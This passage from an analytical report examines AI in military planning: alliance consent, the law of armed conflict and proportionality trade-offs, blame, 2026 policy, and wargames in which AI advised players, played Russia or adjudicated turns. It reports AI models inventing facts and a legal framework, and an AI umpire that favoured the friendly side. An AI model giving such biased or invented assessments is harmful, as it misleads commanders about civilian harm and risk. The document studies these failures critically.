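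Models that anyone can download have weakened part of this argument. In MA-Bench, the best such model, GLM-5.3, scored 0.505, close to Claude Opus 5 at 0.514. A small country could therefore have nearly the same help with mission analysis as a large one. However, GLM comes from a Chinese company, so NATO members may be reluctant to use it, and the best American downloadable model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, scored 0.434. An ally could instead use American planning software, but that software would compare plans using the weights Americans gave to things like civilian losses. If the ally's own officers would count civilian losses near its border three times as heavily, the software may never show them the plans they would like best. The worry about autonomy in the paper that The Republic of Agora reposted would apply to planning software at least as much as to intelligence.

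The second difficulty is that allied systems have to exchange data before they can plan together, and governments guard their data. Konaev and Chahal (2021), in *The Path of Least Resistance*, propose starting with logistics, where a forecast of demand for spare parts is less sensitive than a list of targets. Sharing also creates a new kind of error. Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order* gives a hypothetical case in which three AI-written products seem to confirm one another, although all of them derive from one fictional event in an exercise. The same could happen with a real but mistaken report that passes between national systems, because three allies' reports that rest on one source are no more reliable than that source.

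Lin-Greenberg's third concern is speed, because faster combat leaves governments less time to reach agreement. Suppose software cuts the drafting of options from 19 minutes to one, roughly as in DASH-3. If allied capitals then need six hours to approve a plan, the total time falls from 379 minutes to 361, or by less than 5 per cent. Nearly all the remaining delay is political, so impatient commanders will press governments to decide faster. NATO decides by consensus among 32 members. Even if each had a 95 per cent chance of answering within six hours, independently of the others, all 32 would answer in time only about once in five attempts.

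Governments can shorten this wait by agreeing in advance on some things, such as which targets are always acceptable. That works for cases they have foreseen. In other cases, a commander has to wait, act without some of the allies or choose a plan that needs fewer of them. An adversary can make the wait longer by using AI to spread mistrust, which Lin-Greenberg also expects.

His article makes an argument, and later evidence mostly shows that armies want what he warned would be difficult. *How the Army Fights* calls for American forces to sense, decide, move and strike faster, although it also says they depend on partners. Lacdan (2026), in *LANPAC 2026*, reports that Army leaders named both faster decisions and data that allies' systems can exchange as keys to success in the Pacific. Adamowski (2026), in *US Army, European allies weaving ‘nation-to-nation kill web’ on NATO’s eastern flank*,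 quotes Maj. Gen. Christopher Norrie describing the goal in Europe as "One kill web, nation-to-nation across the eastern flank". A kill web is a network that lets any sensor pass a target to any suitable weapon. If a Polish sensor passes a target to an American weapon, two governments are involved in the decision to fire.

Some of the technical work has gone well enough for armies to use it in large exercises. The US Army's III Armored Corps led one in May and June 2025 that involved more than 7,000 people from six countries. According to the Army's *III Armored Corps concludes Warfighter 25-4, assuring readiness, allied strength*, Maven, an American data and AI system, helped staffs at several levels coordinate planning across the multinational force.

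The same corps has since tried AI on planning itself. On 20 October 2026, the Army reported that it had tested emerging AI tools in a planning exercise with British and Polish partners, according to Eurasia Review. This is close to the right setting for studying alliance judgement, but the short summary doesn't include results for the plans or for how the partners judged them. It would be useful to know how often British or Polish officers rejected a plan that the tools had ranked highly, and whether their reasons were military or political. Those answers would still be limited, because officers in an exercise can only guess what ministers in London or Warsaw would allow.

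### What a test would have to measure

None of the main tests so far has measured how well a model, an officer or the two together can predict what an ally will accept, so there is no evidence from them that people are better at it. MA-Bench checks whether a brief mentions the partners. The DASH experiments scored viability and did not give any ally a veto. Payne's nuclear games were contests between rivals. CSIS's *Calibrating NATO's Vision of AI-Enabled Decision Support* predicts that the alliance will be the global test case for bringing AI into military operations, which would make NATO a natural place to measure this.

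Before a government sends a request to an ally, a desk officer, a defence attaché and a language model each write down the chance that the ally will agree. Someone later scores the forecasts, for example by squaring the gap between the forecast and the result, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0. Lower scores are better. If the ally refuses, a forecast of 90 per cent scores 0.81 and a forecast of 60 per cent scores 0.36.

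Choosing the requests is harder. Governments approve most routine overflights, and if 98 per cent of requests succeed, a forecaster who writes "98 per cent" every time will score about 0.02 on average without knowing anything about the ally. The test therefore needs contested requests, but few arise in a year. Researchers could add past cases, but a language model's training data probably includes the results, such as how the Turkish vote ended. Because allies so often agree with conditions, the forecasters should have to predict the conditions too. Correctly predicting that an ally will open its airfields is not much help if nobody foresaw that it would forbid the fighters to carry bombs.

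## Law, ethics and responsibility for the chosen plan

A plan that every ally accepts may still be illegal. The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, limits how states may fight and applies whether a person or a program devised the plan. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes this law, wrote in a submission to the UN that the people using a system, not the system itself, have to comply with the law.

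Many of the relevant rules are in a 1977 treaty, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The US has not ratified it but accepts many of its rules as customary law. These rules bear most directly on a search for courses of action:

- **Distinction:** Forces may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, and never at civilians or civilian objects.
- **Proportionality:** Forces may not launch an attack if they expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
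- **Precautions:** People who plan or decide on an attack must do what is feasible to verify the target, and must choose weapons and methods that avoid civilian harm or at least minimise it.

### Rules that a search can follow

A staff can turn some legal rules into hard limits. A hard limit removes any plan that breaks the rule from F, the set of plans the search may consider, so the search cannot choose that plan however high it would score. A penalty is weaker. If the software subtracts 500 points for bombing a hospital, a plan that gains 600 points by doing so still has a net gain of 100.

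American planners keep a no-strike list of sites such as hospitals, schools and places of worship, and a separate list of targets that forces may attack only under stated conditions. Commanders add rules of engagement. The law of neutrality also applies. A 1907 Hague convention forbids warring states to move troops across neutral territory, so the overland shortcut to the port should generally have been off limits, however many days it saved.

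Even these rules leave some work for people:

| Rule | What software can check | What a person has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| **No-strike list** | Whether a target is on the list | Whether the list is right and up to date |
| **Neutral territory** | Whether a route crosses the border | Whether the neighbour is still neutral |
| **Minimum distance from a protected site** | The distance | Whether to ask for an exception |
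| **Fire only on a boat that shows hostile intent** | Its speed and heading | Whether its crew means to attack |

A hospital can lose its protection if the enemy uses it to commit harmful acts and ignores a warning to stop. The presence of wounded soldiers or armed guards does not remove that protection. Software that took a hospital off the list of protected sites because a sensor had detected uniforms outside would therefore make a serious legal error.

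Lists also have gaps. A clinic that opened last month may not be on any list, and a program that treats every unlisted building as a permissible target will propose bombing it. Somebody should still have to check what an unlisted building is.

### A missile battery beside an apartment block

Proportionality is much harder to turn into a hard limit. Imagine that the enemy has placed an anti-ship missile battery beside an apartment block overlooking the port. The battery is a lawful target. If it is working when the ships arrive, the staff expects it to kill 30 members of the landing force. With invented figures, the staff has three options:

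| Option | Chance of stopping the battery | Soldiers saved, on average | Civilian deaths expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Large bomb at night, when residents are home** | 95% | 28.5 | 12 |
| **Smaller bombs at midday, when most are at work** | 85% | 25.5 | 4 |
| **Jam the battery's radar during the landing** | 60% | 18 | 0 |

The simplest scoring function would use one exchange rate, *k*, for the number of soldiers' lives that count as much as one civilian life:

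score = soldiers saved − k × civilian deaths

The large bomb scores highest if *k* is below 0.375, the smaller bombs if it is between 0.375 and 1.875, and the jamming if it is above that. If *k* is 1, so that every life counts equally, the large bomb scores 16.5, the smaller bombs 21.5 and the jamming 18.

The treaty gives no value for *k*, and people disagree about what it should be. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the war crimes prosecutor in The Hague thought a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander were unlikely to assign the same relative values. It also expected commanders from different military traditions to disagree in close cases.

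There are also objections to having a single rate at all:

- Military advantage is more than soldiers saved. The same battery matters a great deal on the day of the landing and very little after the port has fallen. Lawyers also dispute how far the safety of the attacker's own troops counts as military advantage.
- A fixed rate would permit any number of civilian deaths if the advantage were large enough. The ICRC's commentary on the protocol rejects this and holds that civilian losses should never be extensive. Some military lawyers reply that the treaty prohibits only excessive losses.
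- An average hides the risk of a disaster. Four expected deaths could mean that about four people will almost certainly die, or that there is a 5 per cent chance of the building collapsing and killing 80.

Adding up the harm over a whole plan can also hide how much of it comes from a single strike. If a plan has 40 strikes and 20 expected civilian deaths, the average is half a death per strike, but 15 of those deaths might come from one strike on a minor fuel store. The law applies to each attack, although several states read "attack" broadly enough to include a coordinated group of strikes. The software should therefore show the expected harm for each strike.

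The best argument for setting an exchange rate between civilians' and soldiers' lives is that every choice of plan implies one anyway. For example, a commander who picks a large bomb over smaller ones may be accepting eight more civilian deaths to save three more soldiers. If another commander would refuse that trade, civilians in the first commander's district are less safe than those in the second's for no good reason. Writing the rate down would at least expose the difference.

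A headquarters can also use a number to decide who should make the judgement. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American commanders needed approval from Washington for strikes that they expected to kill about 30 civilians or more. Under this rule, someone more senior judged the hardest cases, but a strike expected to kill 29 civilians was not lawful merely because it fell below the threshold.

Software could do something similar with *k* by reporting the values at which the recommendation changes. The commander would then know that choosing the large bomb means valuing a civilian's life at less than three eighths of a soldier's. A lawyer would still have to advise whether each option was lawful, because the highest-scoring option could be illegal even if several lower-scoring ones were legal.

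### Finding a less harmful option

The strongest case for using machines here is that they may find a less harmful option that nobody on the staff had thought of. For example, a search might find that the battery runs on a generator in a car park 300 metres from the apartments. Destroying the generator would have the same 85 per cent chance of stopping the battery as the midday bombing, but only 0.5 expected civilian deaths.

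This discovery also matters legally. A commander who knows about the generator and still orders the midday bombing expects eight times as many civilian deaths for the same advantage, and would need a very good reason. Many states interpret "feasible" precautions as those that are practically possible in the circumstances. A search that takes software a minute is easier to call feasible than one that takes a staff two days, so a headquarters that has the software may eventually find it hard to justify not using it to look for less harmful options.

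The benefit of planning software depends on how the force uses the time it saves. If software halves the average number of civilian deaths per strike but allows three times as many strikes, total deaths rise by 50 per cent. Supporters can reply that more strikes might end the war sooner, which is possible but hard to establish in advance.

Searches also tend to favour plans whose harms the simulator has underestimated, including civilian deaths. Someone who has not seen the ranking should therefore re-estimate the harm from the leading plan, preferably with different data.

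### Choices made before the review

The generator might never have appeared on the list if the developers had allowed the software only to bomb or jam the battery itself, because the software would not have examined what the battery depends on. The list also would not include warning the residents or offering the garrison a chance to leave unless somebody had added those actions to the software. A reviewer who rejects a harmful option still cannot choose a better one that the software could not generate.

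Someone also has to decide which harms to count. The battery might draw its power from an electrical substation that also runs the city's water pumps. Bombing the substation at night might kill nobody, so a program that counts only deaths from the blast would report no civilian harm, even if a hospital had no water two days later. *Deciding under algorithms* (2026), an article on the ICRC's law and policy blog, deals with this kind of infrastructure, which is deeply interconnected in cities. Armed forces increasingly use AI tools to guide decisions that could affect it. Most lawyers accept that planners have to consider some foreseeable indirect harm, but they disagree about how remote it can be.

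The data may also leave people out. If the program counts residents by their mobile phones and only 60 per cent carry one, its estimate of 12 deaths from the large bomb should be 20. Bruun and Bo (2025), in *‘Constant care’ must be taken to address bias in military AI*, connect such biases to armed forces' duty under the 1977 protocol to take constant care to spare civilians in all military operations. The duty covers more than the final decision to attack, so it gives a staff a legal reason to check the population data before the search begins.

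The order of the list is also an ethical choice, because officers in a hurry may give the first option most of their attention. Sorting by chance of success puts the large bomb first, while sorting by fewest civilian deaths puts the jamming first. According to Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), armed forces already use AI when they choose targets, decide what kind of force to use and judge how much the likely civilian harm should count.

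### Support without replacement

The ICRC accepts that well-designed decision aids may reduce civilian harm, but it wants these tools to support human decisions without hindering or replacing them. The ICRC's *Artificial intelligence in military decision-making* (2024) applies this principle to legal determinations about the use of force and proposes limits on how armed forces design and use the tools.

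If a program estimates the number of people in a building more accurately than a tired officer, an officer who insists on their own estimate may kill more civilians. This is a good reason to use the program's estimate, but a much weaker reason to let the program decide whether the expected deaths are excessive. Researchers can check a casualty estimate against what happened, but they have no agreed answers for checking a program's judgement of what is excessive.

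A more serious difficulty for the ICRC's position is that "support" and "replace" can look identical from outside. In both cases the software recommends a plan and an officer approves it. The difference is what the officer knew, how long they had to decide and whether they could have chosen another plan.

### Who takes the blame

An officer who had very little control can still be blamed for the outcome. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares people who work with automated systems to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the passengers. The person absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

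One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to fly the aircraft by hand with confusing information. They made serious mistakes, but she argues that automation had also left them with little practice at this kind of flying, and that public discussion concentrated on pilot error.

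Suppose an officer on a planning staff has two minutes to approve a midday bombing, the population data is wrong, and 40 people die. The officer's name is on the approval, but the developer who chose the data and the general who set the two-minute limit may not appear in the record.

The best argument for holding commanders responsible for a plan found by software is that they have always answered for things they did not personally control. The law can hold them responsible for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to act. A general who could blame the software would also have less reason to test it properly. This argument is strong for a general, who could have delayed using the software or demanded better data, but weak for an officer who had two minutes to judge the plan. Blame should go mainly to whoever had the power to prevent the harm,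 which may be several people.

Under criminal law, an honest mistake caused by bad data may leave nobody guilty, because war crimes generally require intent or knowledge, though recklessness may be enough in some courts. The state is still responsible for what its armed forces do. The officer who chose the plan may escape prosecution but lose their career, while the conditions that led to the mistake stay the same.

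### When the machine gives directions

In *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs* (2023), the philosophers Robert Sparrow and Adam Henschke expect many military human-machine teams to resemble the minotaur, which had a bull's head on a human body. Advocates of such teams compare them to a centaur, with a human head directing an animal's body. But computers have advanced quickly at tasks such as analysing data and choosing between options, while robots still struggle to climb through a ruined building. An army might therefore use people for the physical work and AI to direct them.

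Commanders might also accept AI direction of soldiers for an ethical reason. The argument is that if soldiers are more likely to survive when AI directs them, a commander who insists on human direction is risking their lives for a principle.

The best reply is that following a machine's plan is different from being under its command. A headquarters can still set the aim, change the plan or call it off, just as a driver using a navigation program can still turn off the road. This reply is fairly convincing for the port, where the staff has days. It is less convincing if the software revises every unit's orders each minute, because people could still switch it off but might have no workable plan to replace it.

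A soldier must refuse an order that is clearly illegal. But an artillery crew that receives only coordinates can't tell whether the target is a generator or a clinic. Even when a person sends the coordinates, the crew relies on someone else to have checked the target. If software sends them, the force needs to know who checked it.

### The rules in late 2026

The best-known US policy in this area is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which took effect on 25 January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. But it covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems, so it doesn't seem to apply to most planning tools. A program that ranks courses of action for a staff to read is not a weapon system in the ordinary sense.

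The boundary is less clear if the software passes its choices directly to a weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the software kill chain, which runs from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system in its own right. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* proposes keeping the Pentagon directive's basic structure and tightening its definitions.

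The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version since the deadline passed on 3 September. The memorandum also rescinded President Biden's October 2024 memorandum on AI and national security and called for new policy on AI in national security systems, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*. That policy could affect planning software more than the directive does, because it would apply whether or not the software is classified as a weapon.

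The Pentagon also revised its doctrine for choosing targets in April 2026, but did not release it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a new chapter about a future in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them. According to the doctrine, there are serious moral and legal dilemmas and a need for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but it does not provide those guidelines. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, which does not contradict the chapter because the official was describing current practice.

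NATO's revised AI strategy of July 2024 covers military AI in general, and so covers planning tools. It keeps the principles the allies adopted in 2021, including lawfulness, traceability and clear human responsibility. The principles do not specify what a commander must see before approving a plan.

The most direct international statement on planning tools came from the February 2026 summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in A Coruña, Spain. *Pathways to Action* (REAIM, 2026) states that decision-support systems should support human judgement and not replace it. The appropriate degree of human involvement depends on the circumstances, including people's training and fatigue. The text also recommends audit trails and clear chains of command.

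This text is not legally binding, and fewer countries have endorsed it than its predecessor. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* reports that 35 of the 85 countries at the summit signed it there. The Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) later listed 45 countries, still not including the US or China. More than 60 had endorsed the 2024 text, according to RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore.

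The UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/58 on military AI in December 2025. The United States and Russia were among its opponents, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The resolution led to informal discussions in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026, which Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, describes as the first such gathering under UN auspices. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, the resolution called for a factual summary of these discussions, not for negotiations on rules.

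Talks have gone further on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention once someone activates them. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that 128 states agreed on 21 November 2026 to work towards an accord by 2028, but left open whether it would be binding. An accord limited to these weapons would probably not cover software that recommends a plan to a commander.

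### When approval counts as a decision

None of these texts defines how much a commander must know for approval to be a real decision. A commander does not need to understand the software's internal calculations, any more than they need to understand the guidance system of a missile. For the strike on the battery, they should know at least:

- which hard limits the search followed, and when somebody last updated the no-strike list
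- whether the staff looked for less harmful options, and why it rejected any it found
- the likely and worst-case civilian harm, and what the estimate leaves out
- which assumption or value of *k* would change the recommendation
- how well the software has performed on similar problems, and where it has failed

Courts judge proportionality by what a reasonable commander could have expected from the information available at the time, not by how many people died. The staff should therefore save what the commander saw, including the lower-ranked options.

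The commander must also be able to act on what they know. They need to be able to add a restraint, change a weight, include a new kind of action and run the search again. They must also be able to reject every option without leaving the force with no plan. If the staff has already loaded the ships for only one course of action when the commander sees it, refusing would make the force miss its ten-day deadline. The commander should see the choice before that happens, with at least one alternative ready.

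Sometimes an officer has no time to weigh the options. The important decision is then the earlier one to let the software act within certain limits, so the record should name the person who set those limits as well as the officer who approved the plan.

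## What exercises and headquarters have tried

Benchmarks and software sprints mostly test one planning step at a time. An exercise has to put the steps together, which means settling who frames the problem, who proposes options, who adjudicates and who has the final word. Five recent exercises settled this differently:

| Exercise | Who wrote the scenario | Who proposed moves | Who adjudicated | Who decided | What the organisers recorded |
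|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Snow Globe** (CIA, April 2025) | Organisers | Players, each with an AI assistant | Not stated | Players | Survey answers and chat logs |
| **Arctic crisis game** (George Mason University, November 2025) | Organisers | Officers for NATO, AI for Russia | Not stated, though a gamemaster added new developments | Officers by majority, AI for Russia | Opinions of the players and four experts |
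| **Staff College exercise** (US Army, November 2025) | The college | Students | AI, with corrections from students | Students | Number and length of turns, observers' opinions |
| **Frontlines of Rasputitsa** (NATO, November 2025) | Designers, who also tested AI on this | AI alone, then people with AI | AI alone, then people with AI | AI alone, then people | How well AI followed the rules, without published figures |
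| **Global 21** (US Naval War College) | The college, for the Pacific Fleet | Players | Experts with a simulator | Players | AI's findings alongside those of human analysts |

People wrote the scenario in at least four of the five, so these exercises provide very little evidence about how well AI can state the problem.

### An assistant for every player

*Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes a CIA game in which AI advised the players. The agency worked with In-Q-Tel, a firm that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies. Six players had to develop a response to a crisis between countries with made-up names. Each chose an assistant, built on GPT-4o, with one of six temperaments. The Pacifist preferred the least aggressive option and the Aggressor the most aggressive, while the other four favoured the short term, the long term, detail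 or the big picture.

In a survey after the game, three quarters of the respondents said their assistant had suggested a course of action they had not considered, and the same share said it had helped them or their team achieve their goals. Three quarters of six is not a whole number, so perhaps only four of the six players answered, and three of them agreed with each statement. The average rating of 4.25 out of 5 is also possible with four whole-number scores, but not with six.

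These are impressions, and Brennan and colleagues do not report whether the new courses of action were any good or how a group without assistants handled the same crisis. All the respondents agreed that their assistant "seemed accurate", but the model had made up some of what it told them about the fictional countries. Brennan and colleagues consider this inventiveness a benefit in a wargame, where AI has to blend fact with fiction, but a headquarters planning a real operation would have to treat it as a fault.

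The chat logs are more informative because they record what people did. Players used their assistants to orient themselves, look up facts, explain concepts, compare courses of action, organise information and draft text. Only one player, who had much more experience writing prompts, asked an assistant for its sources and reasoning. Long answers seemed to put people off even when the content was useful.

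The assistants' temperaments also affected the advice, so a player's choice of adviser partly determined the advice they got. When a player asked the Tactician about Ukraine, it covered the short and long term but steered the player towards Ukraine's immediate role. In the Taiwan Strait wargame, by contrast, teams of simulated pacifists and sociopaths made much the same choices. The underlying model can also limit how much temperament matters. In earlier tests, a much smaller model often favoured negotiation even when its assigned temperament called for something else.

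### ChatGPT as Russia

*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a crisis game in which an off-the-shelf version of ChatGPT played Russia. The National Security Institute at George Mason University brought together fifteen defence attachés and senior officers from twelve NATO countries to play against it. The crisis began when a Russian drilling platform, with a naval escort, anchored near Svalbard in waters where Norway controls economic activity. In each turn, the participants had thirty minutes to agree on a response by majority. If they failed, the alliance took no joint action, although individual countries could still act.

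The AI's instructions told it to weigh Russia's priorities, the influence of its institutions and the risk of escalation, then make a single national decision. They included a penalty for escalation:

penalty = (risk of NATO retaliation + Chinese disapproval + domestic instability) ÷ 3

With invented ratings out of ten, a nuclear threat might score 9, 8 and 4, for a penalty of 7. A ban on oil exports might score 3, 1 and 2, for a penalty of 2. The penalties therefore favored pressure short of open conflict, which the AI chose throughout the game.

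When Norway tried to board the platform, the AI sent armed coast guard ships to block the approach. It also protested to the UN Security Council, banned exports of Arctic crude oil and released staged footage that presented the boarding as aggression. The officers split between those who wanted to continue and those who feared losing the public argument. This kind of disagreement could show a planning staff where an alliance might divide.

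Wolfe concludes that the AI did well at creating the difficult trade-offs a human team would produce. But no human team played Russia in the same crisis for comparison, so the assessment depends on the opinions of the officers and four specialists on Russia, who did not always agree.

The specialists found the AI too logical. It never made a nuclear threat, sent a personal message from one leader to another or took a disproportionate risk. The AI players in Payne's games were much less restrained. They were different models, and their rules generally rewarded escalation, whereas Wolfe's instructions penalised it. A staff using either game to predict Russia's behaviour would learn at least as much about the designers' choices as about Russia.

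Some players also thought the AI followed a set path. If NATO used force, the instructions raised the weight of Russia's defence ministry by 0.1, which was too little to change the AI's behaviour much. Players felt that the pressure increased whatever they did. Wolfe suggests larger shifts, such as much greater tolerance of risk after a humiliation, though someone would then have to decide what counts as a humiliation for the Russian government.

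Some mistakes were factual. The AI offered Poland better terms for Russian liquefied natural gas, which Russia does not sell to Poland. It also declared a "Scientific Safety Zone" under a 1974 treaty on safety at sea, but the Latvian attaché pointed out that the treaty does not provide for such zones. A false legal claim can be realistic, since a government might make one deliberately. Wolfe credits the AI with forcing a debate over a legal framework it had made up. But the players need to know whether the enemy is lying or the model has made a mistake. The gamemaster checked only for obvious errors and did not rewrite the AI's decisions.

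A better record of the AI's reasoning might have helped. The AI was told to give a rationale of two or three sentences, which usually described what a move achieved. Wolfe recommends that the AI also list the alternatives it considered and explain why it rejected them.

### Letting AI decide the outcome

At the US Army Command and General Staff College, students wrote the plans and AI worked out what happened next. Small Wars Journal's *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College* is an account by instructors and students who took part. Over three days, two groups of 16 officers developed courses of action for a task force that had to break through an enemy's defences in the Indo-Pacific and restore access by sea. On 12 November 2025, they tested these plans in a wargame. Each turn worked like this:

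1. The students entered every unit's task, purpose and location in a spreadsheet with a fixed format.
2. An operator passed the rows to a language model agent on Vantage, an Army data platform. The agent already had the scenario, military doctrine, descriptions of the enemy and tables of missile probabilities.
3. The agent wrote 800 to 1,200 words on losses, new positions, supplies and intelligence.
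4. The students spent 60 to 90 seconds checking the result, corrected it if necessary and began the next turn.

A turn took 15 to 25 minutes. The groups completed nine turns in under three hours, while teams using manual methods completed two at most. The article calls this a fivefold gain, but it also gives nine as the total for both groups. If they played separately, each averaged four and a half turns, a little over twice as many as the best manual team. The manual baseline is also uncertain, because Hauck (2026), in *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration*, gives it as about two turns a day, which would make the gain in speed larger. The AI clearly saved time, but these accounts do not establish how much.

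The article also claims, misleadingly, that hundreds of random simulations inside each turn made the nine turns equivalent to 900. Repeating one set of moves a hundred times shows how much the result depends on luck, but it doesn't let either side change its plans between repetitions, as both could in a hundred real turns.

There is less evidence about quality. The article reports that students with AI identified 40 per cent more risks and alternative developments than those without it, but does not explain who counted these or whether the extra risks were real. Senior observers thought the final plans were comparable to those of an experienced headquarters, but this is an informed opinion rather than a measurement, and the article does not mention any attempt to hide from the observers which plans came from the AI-assisted groups.

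More convincing evidence came in the sixth turn, when the agent identified a critical fuel shortage at a staging base that the students in charge of supplies had missed. Keeping track of fuel across many units is tedious, and people do it badly when they are short of time. The staff could also check the warning against its own figures.

The students had to correct the agent too. They raised the enemy's lethality when the agent underestimated how many missiles would arrive together, and they stopped supply units from moving without orders. Earlier versions had sometimes favoured the friendly side unacceptably. This bias makes every plan look better than it is, so a staff may have little motivation to look for it.

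In this exercise, the officers who corrected the umpire had also written the plans being tested. To their credit, they made the enemy stronger when they thought it necessary. A tired staff with a favourite plan might be slower to do the same, so an officer from outside the planning team should make the final rulings.

NATO's Joint Warfare Centre in Norway gave AI even more freedom in a wargame called Frontlines of Rasputitsa. The centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) describes three phases. In the first, AI played a complete game without people and produced a coherent story, but made critical procedural errors. In the second, it helped people play, and was better at teaching them the rules than at carrying out moves accurately. For the third, the designers rewrote the rules in a more structured format, and the AI followed them much better.

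The centre has published no figures for these results, so the size of the improvement is unknown. If the same people took part in both cooperative phases, some of the improvement may have come from practice. The failure in the first phase is still a useful warning. A model can write a gripping account of a battalion crossing a river even if the rules require a bridge and the enemy has destroyed it, and a reader following the story may not think to check whether the bridge is still there.

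### What mattered in Global 21

The Naval War College used AI to help analyse events as they unfolded in Global 21, a game with more than 700 participants that ran for nine 20-hour days. Experts still adjudicated the game, using a simulator for the narrower, mostly physical question of which ships could find and track certain others.

The simulator changed who made some of the decisions, because it needed exact courses, speeds and positions, which commanders in an operational-level game do not usually set. A few players therefore acted as subordinate commanders and filled in these details. Analysts had to keep their decisions separate from those of the main players, because the college might otherwise have attributed a captain's choice to an admiral.

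To analyze the game, Compton and colleagues loaded its data into MAGE, an AI system from the Air Force Wargaming Institute. They kept MAGE's findings separate from those of the human analysts and then compared the two. This comparison is better evidence than a survey of people who have just used a tool, because the AI's findings can be checked against the analysts'.

The AI tools were better at describing events in the game than at judging their importance, which might become clear only several turns later or in combination with the enemy's response. In the attack on the port, for example, an AI might correctly report the loss of a tanker aircraft on day two and a gap in air cover on day four but never connect them. MA-Bench similarly found that AI was worse at drawing inferences from facts than at stating them.

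Compton and colleagues partly blamed their own data. Several adjudicators might describe the same clash, one using a ship's name and another its hull number. One decision might be recorded across a slide, a spreadsheet and somebody's notes. Experienced analysts could piece this together because they knew the scenario and the people who wrote the notes. The AI had none of that knowledge unless the files contained it.

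As a remedy, Compton and colleagues propose giving each unit a single identifier and recording every decision with its time, reason and result. This would help human analysts even if AI did not improve. It would also make later tests fairer, since nobody can now tell how much of the failure came from the tools and how much from the files. Compton and colleagues limit their conclusions to the tools and data they used, and they do not report how many of MAGE's findings matched the analysts'.

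### Agent Network and Maven

In a headquarters, AI's output may lead to real orders. The Pentagon launched its most ambitious project of this kind, Agent Network, on 25 June 2026. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office leads the project in partnership with the Pacific, Southern and European commands, according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* reports that its agents will analyse operational data and recommend courses of action. The first uses involve military decision-making and predictive targeting.

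Edwards (2026), in *Pentagon Launches ‘Agent Network’ to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management*, describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options within seconds. This differs from the exercises, in which people began with a problem and asked AI for help. With continuous scanning, the software's settings help determine which events reach the commander as problems.

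Cameron Stanley, who heads the Pentagon's AI office, promised to keep "human judgment at the center of every targeting decision". That promise does not necessarily cover what the agents leave out, or a recommendation about supply routes.

The Pentagon still had testing and operational evaluation to do when it launched Agent Network. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, noted continuing concerns about the power and governance of software agents. The launch announcements therefore show what the Pentagon wants Agent Network to do, but not whether it helps commanders make better decisions.

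The project builds on command software from Palantir, according to the Potomac Officers Club, which runs conferences for defence contractors. Palantir also makes the Maven Smart System, which gathers and summarises intelligence. The III Armored Corps used it for planning in its 2025 exercise, but accounts of its use in the 2026 operations are mostly about targeting.

*Как Project Maven внедрил ИИ в цепочку поражения целей*, a Russian translation of Lewis-Kraus's article in *The New Yorker*, reports that military users could open Claude, Anthropic's language model, from a menu in Maven. News leaked in February that Claude had played some part in the operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The Pentagon also appears to have wanted it for the bombing of Iran. On the first day of that campaign, more than 175 people, most of them young girls, died at a primary school in Minab.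 Commentators speculated about whether Claude had contributed to the deaths, and Democrats in Congress asked for a detailed account of how the military had used AI.

The technologist Kevin Baker objected that Claude was a distraction. Maven had existed for about ten years and had only recently gained features based on language models, so he thought it was more important to ask how Maven had changed the process of choosing targets. Lewis-Kraus's account does not establish what Claude did in either operation. It also contains no evidence that Claude or Maven generated or compared courses of action, so readers can learn very little from it about how well either system would plan a campaign.

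The US Army's cyber headquarters has been more specific about how it divides work with AI. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) reports that the command began building agents in April for a few jobs, such as data engineering, and later mapped out a whole cyber protection team of agents. For each task, its leaders ask whether an agent can act alone or a person should check the result. The commander, Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, said people still oversaw all the work and checked it every day. This is a sensible way to extend an agent's authority if the command records errors. But defending a network produces frequent and fairly clear feedback, whereas a headquarters may plan only a few major operations a year.

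### Other armed forces

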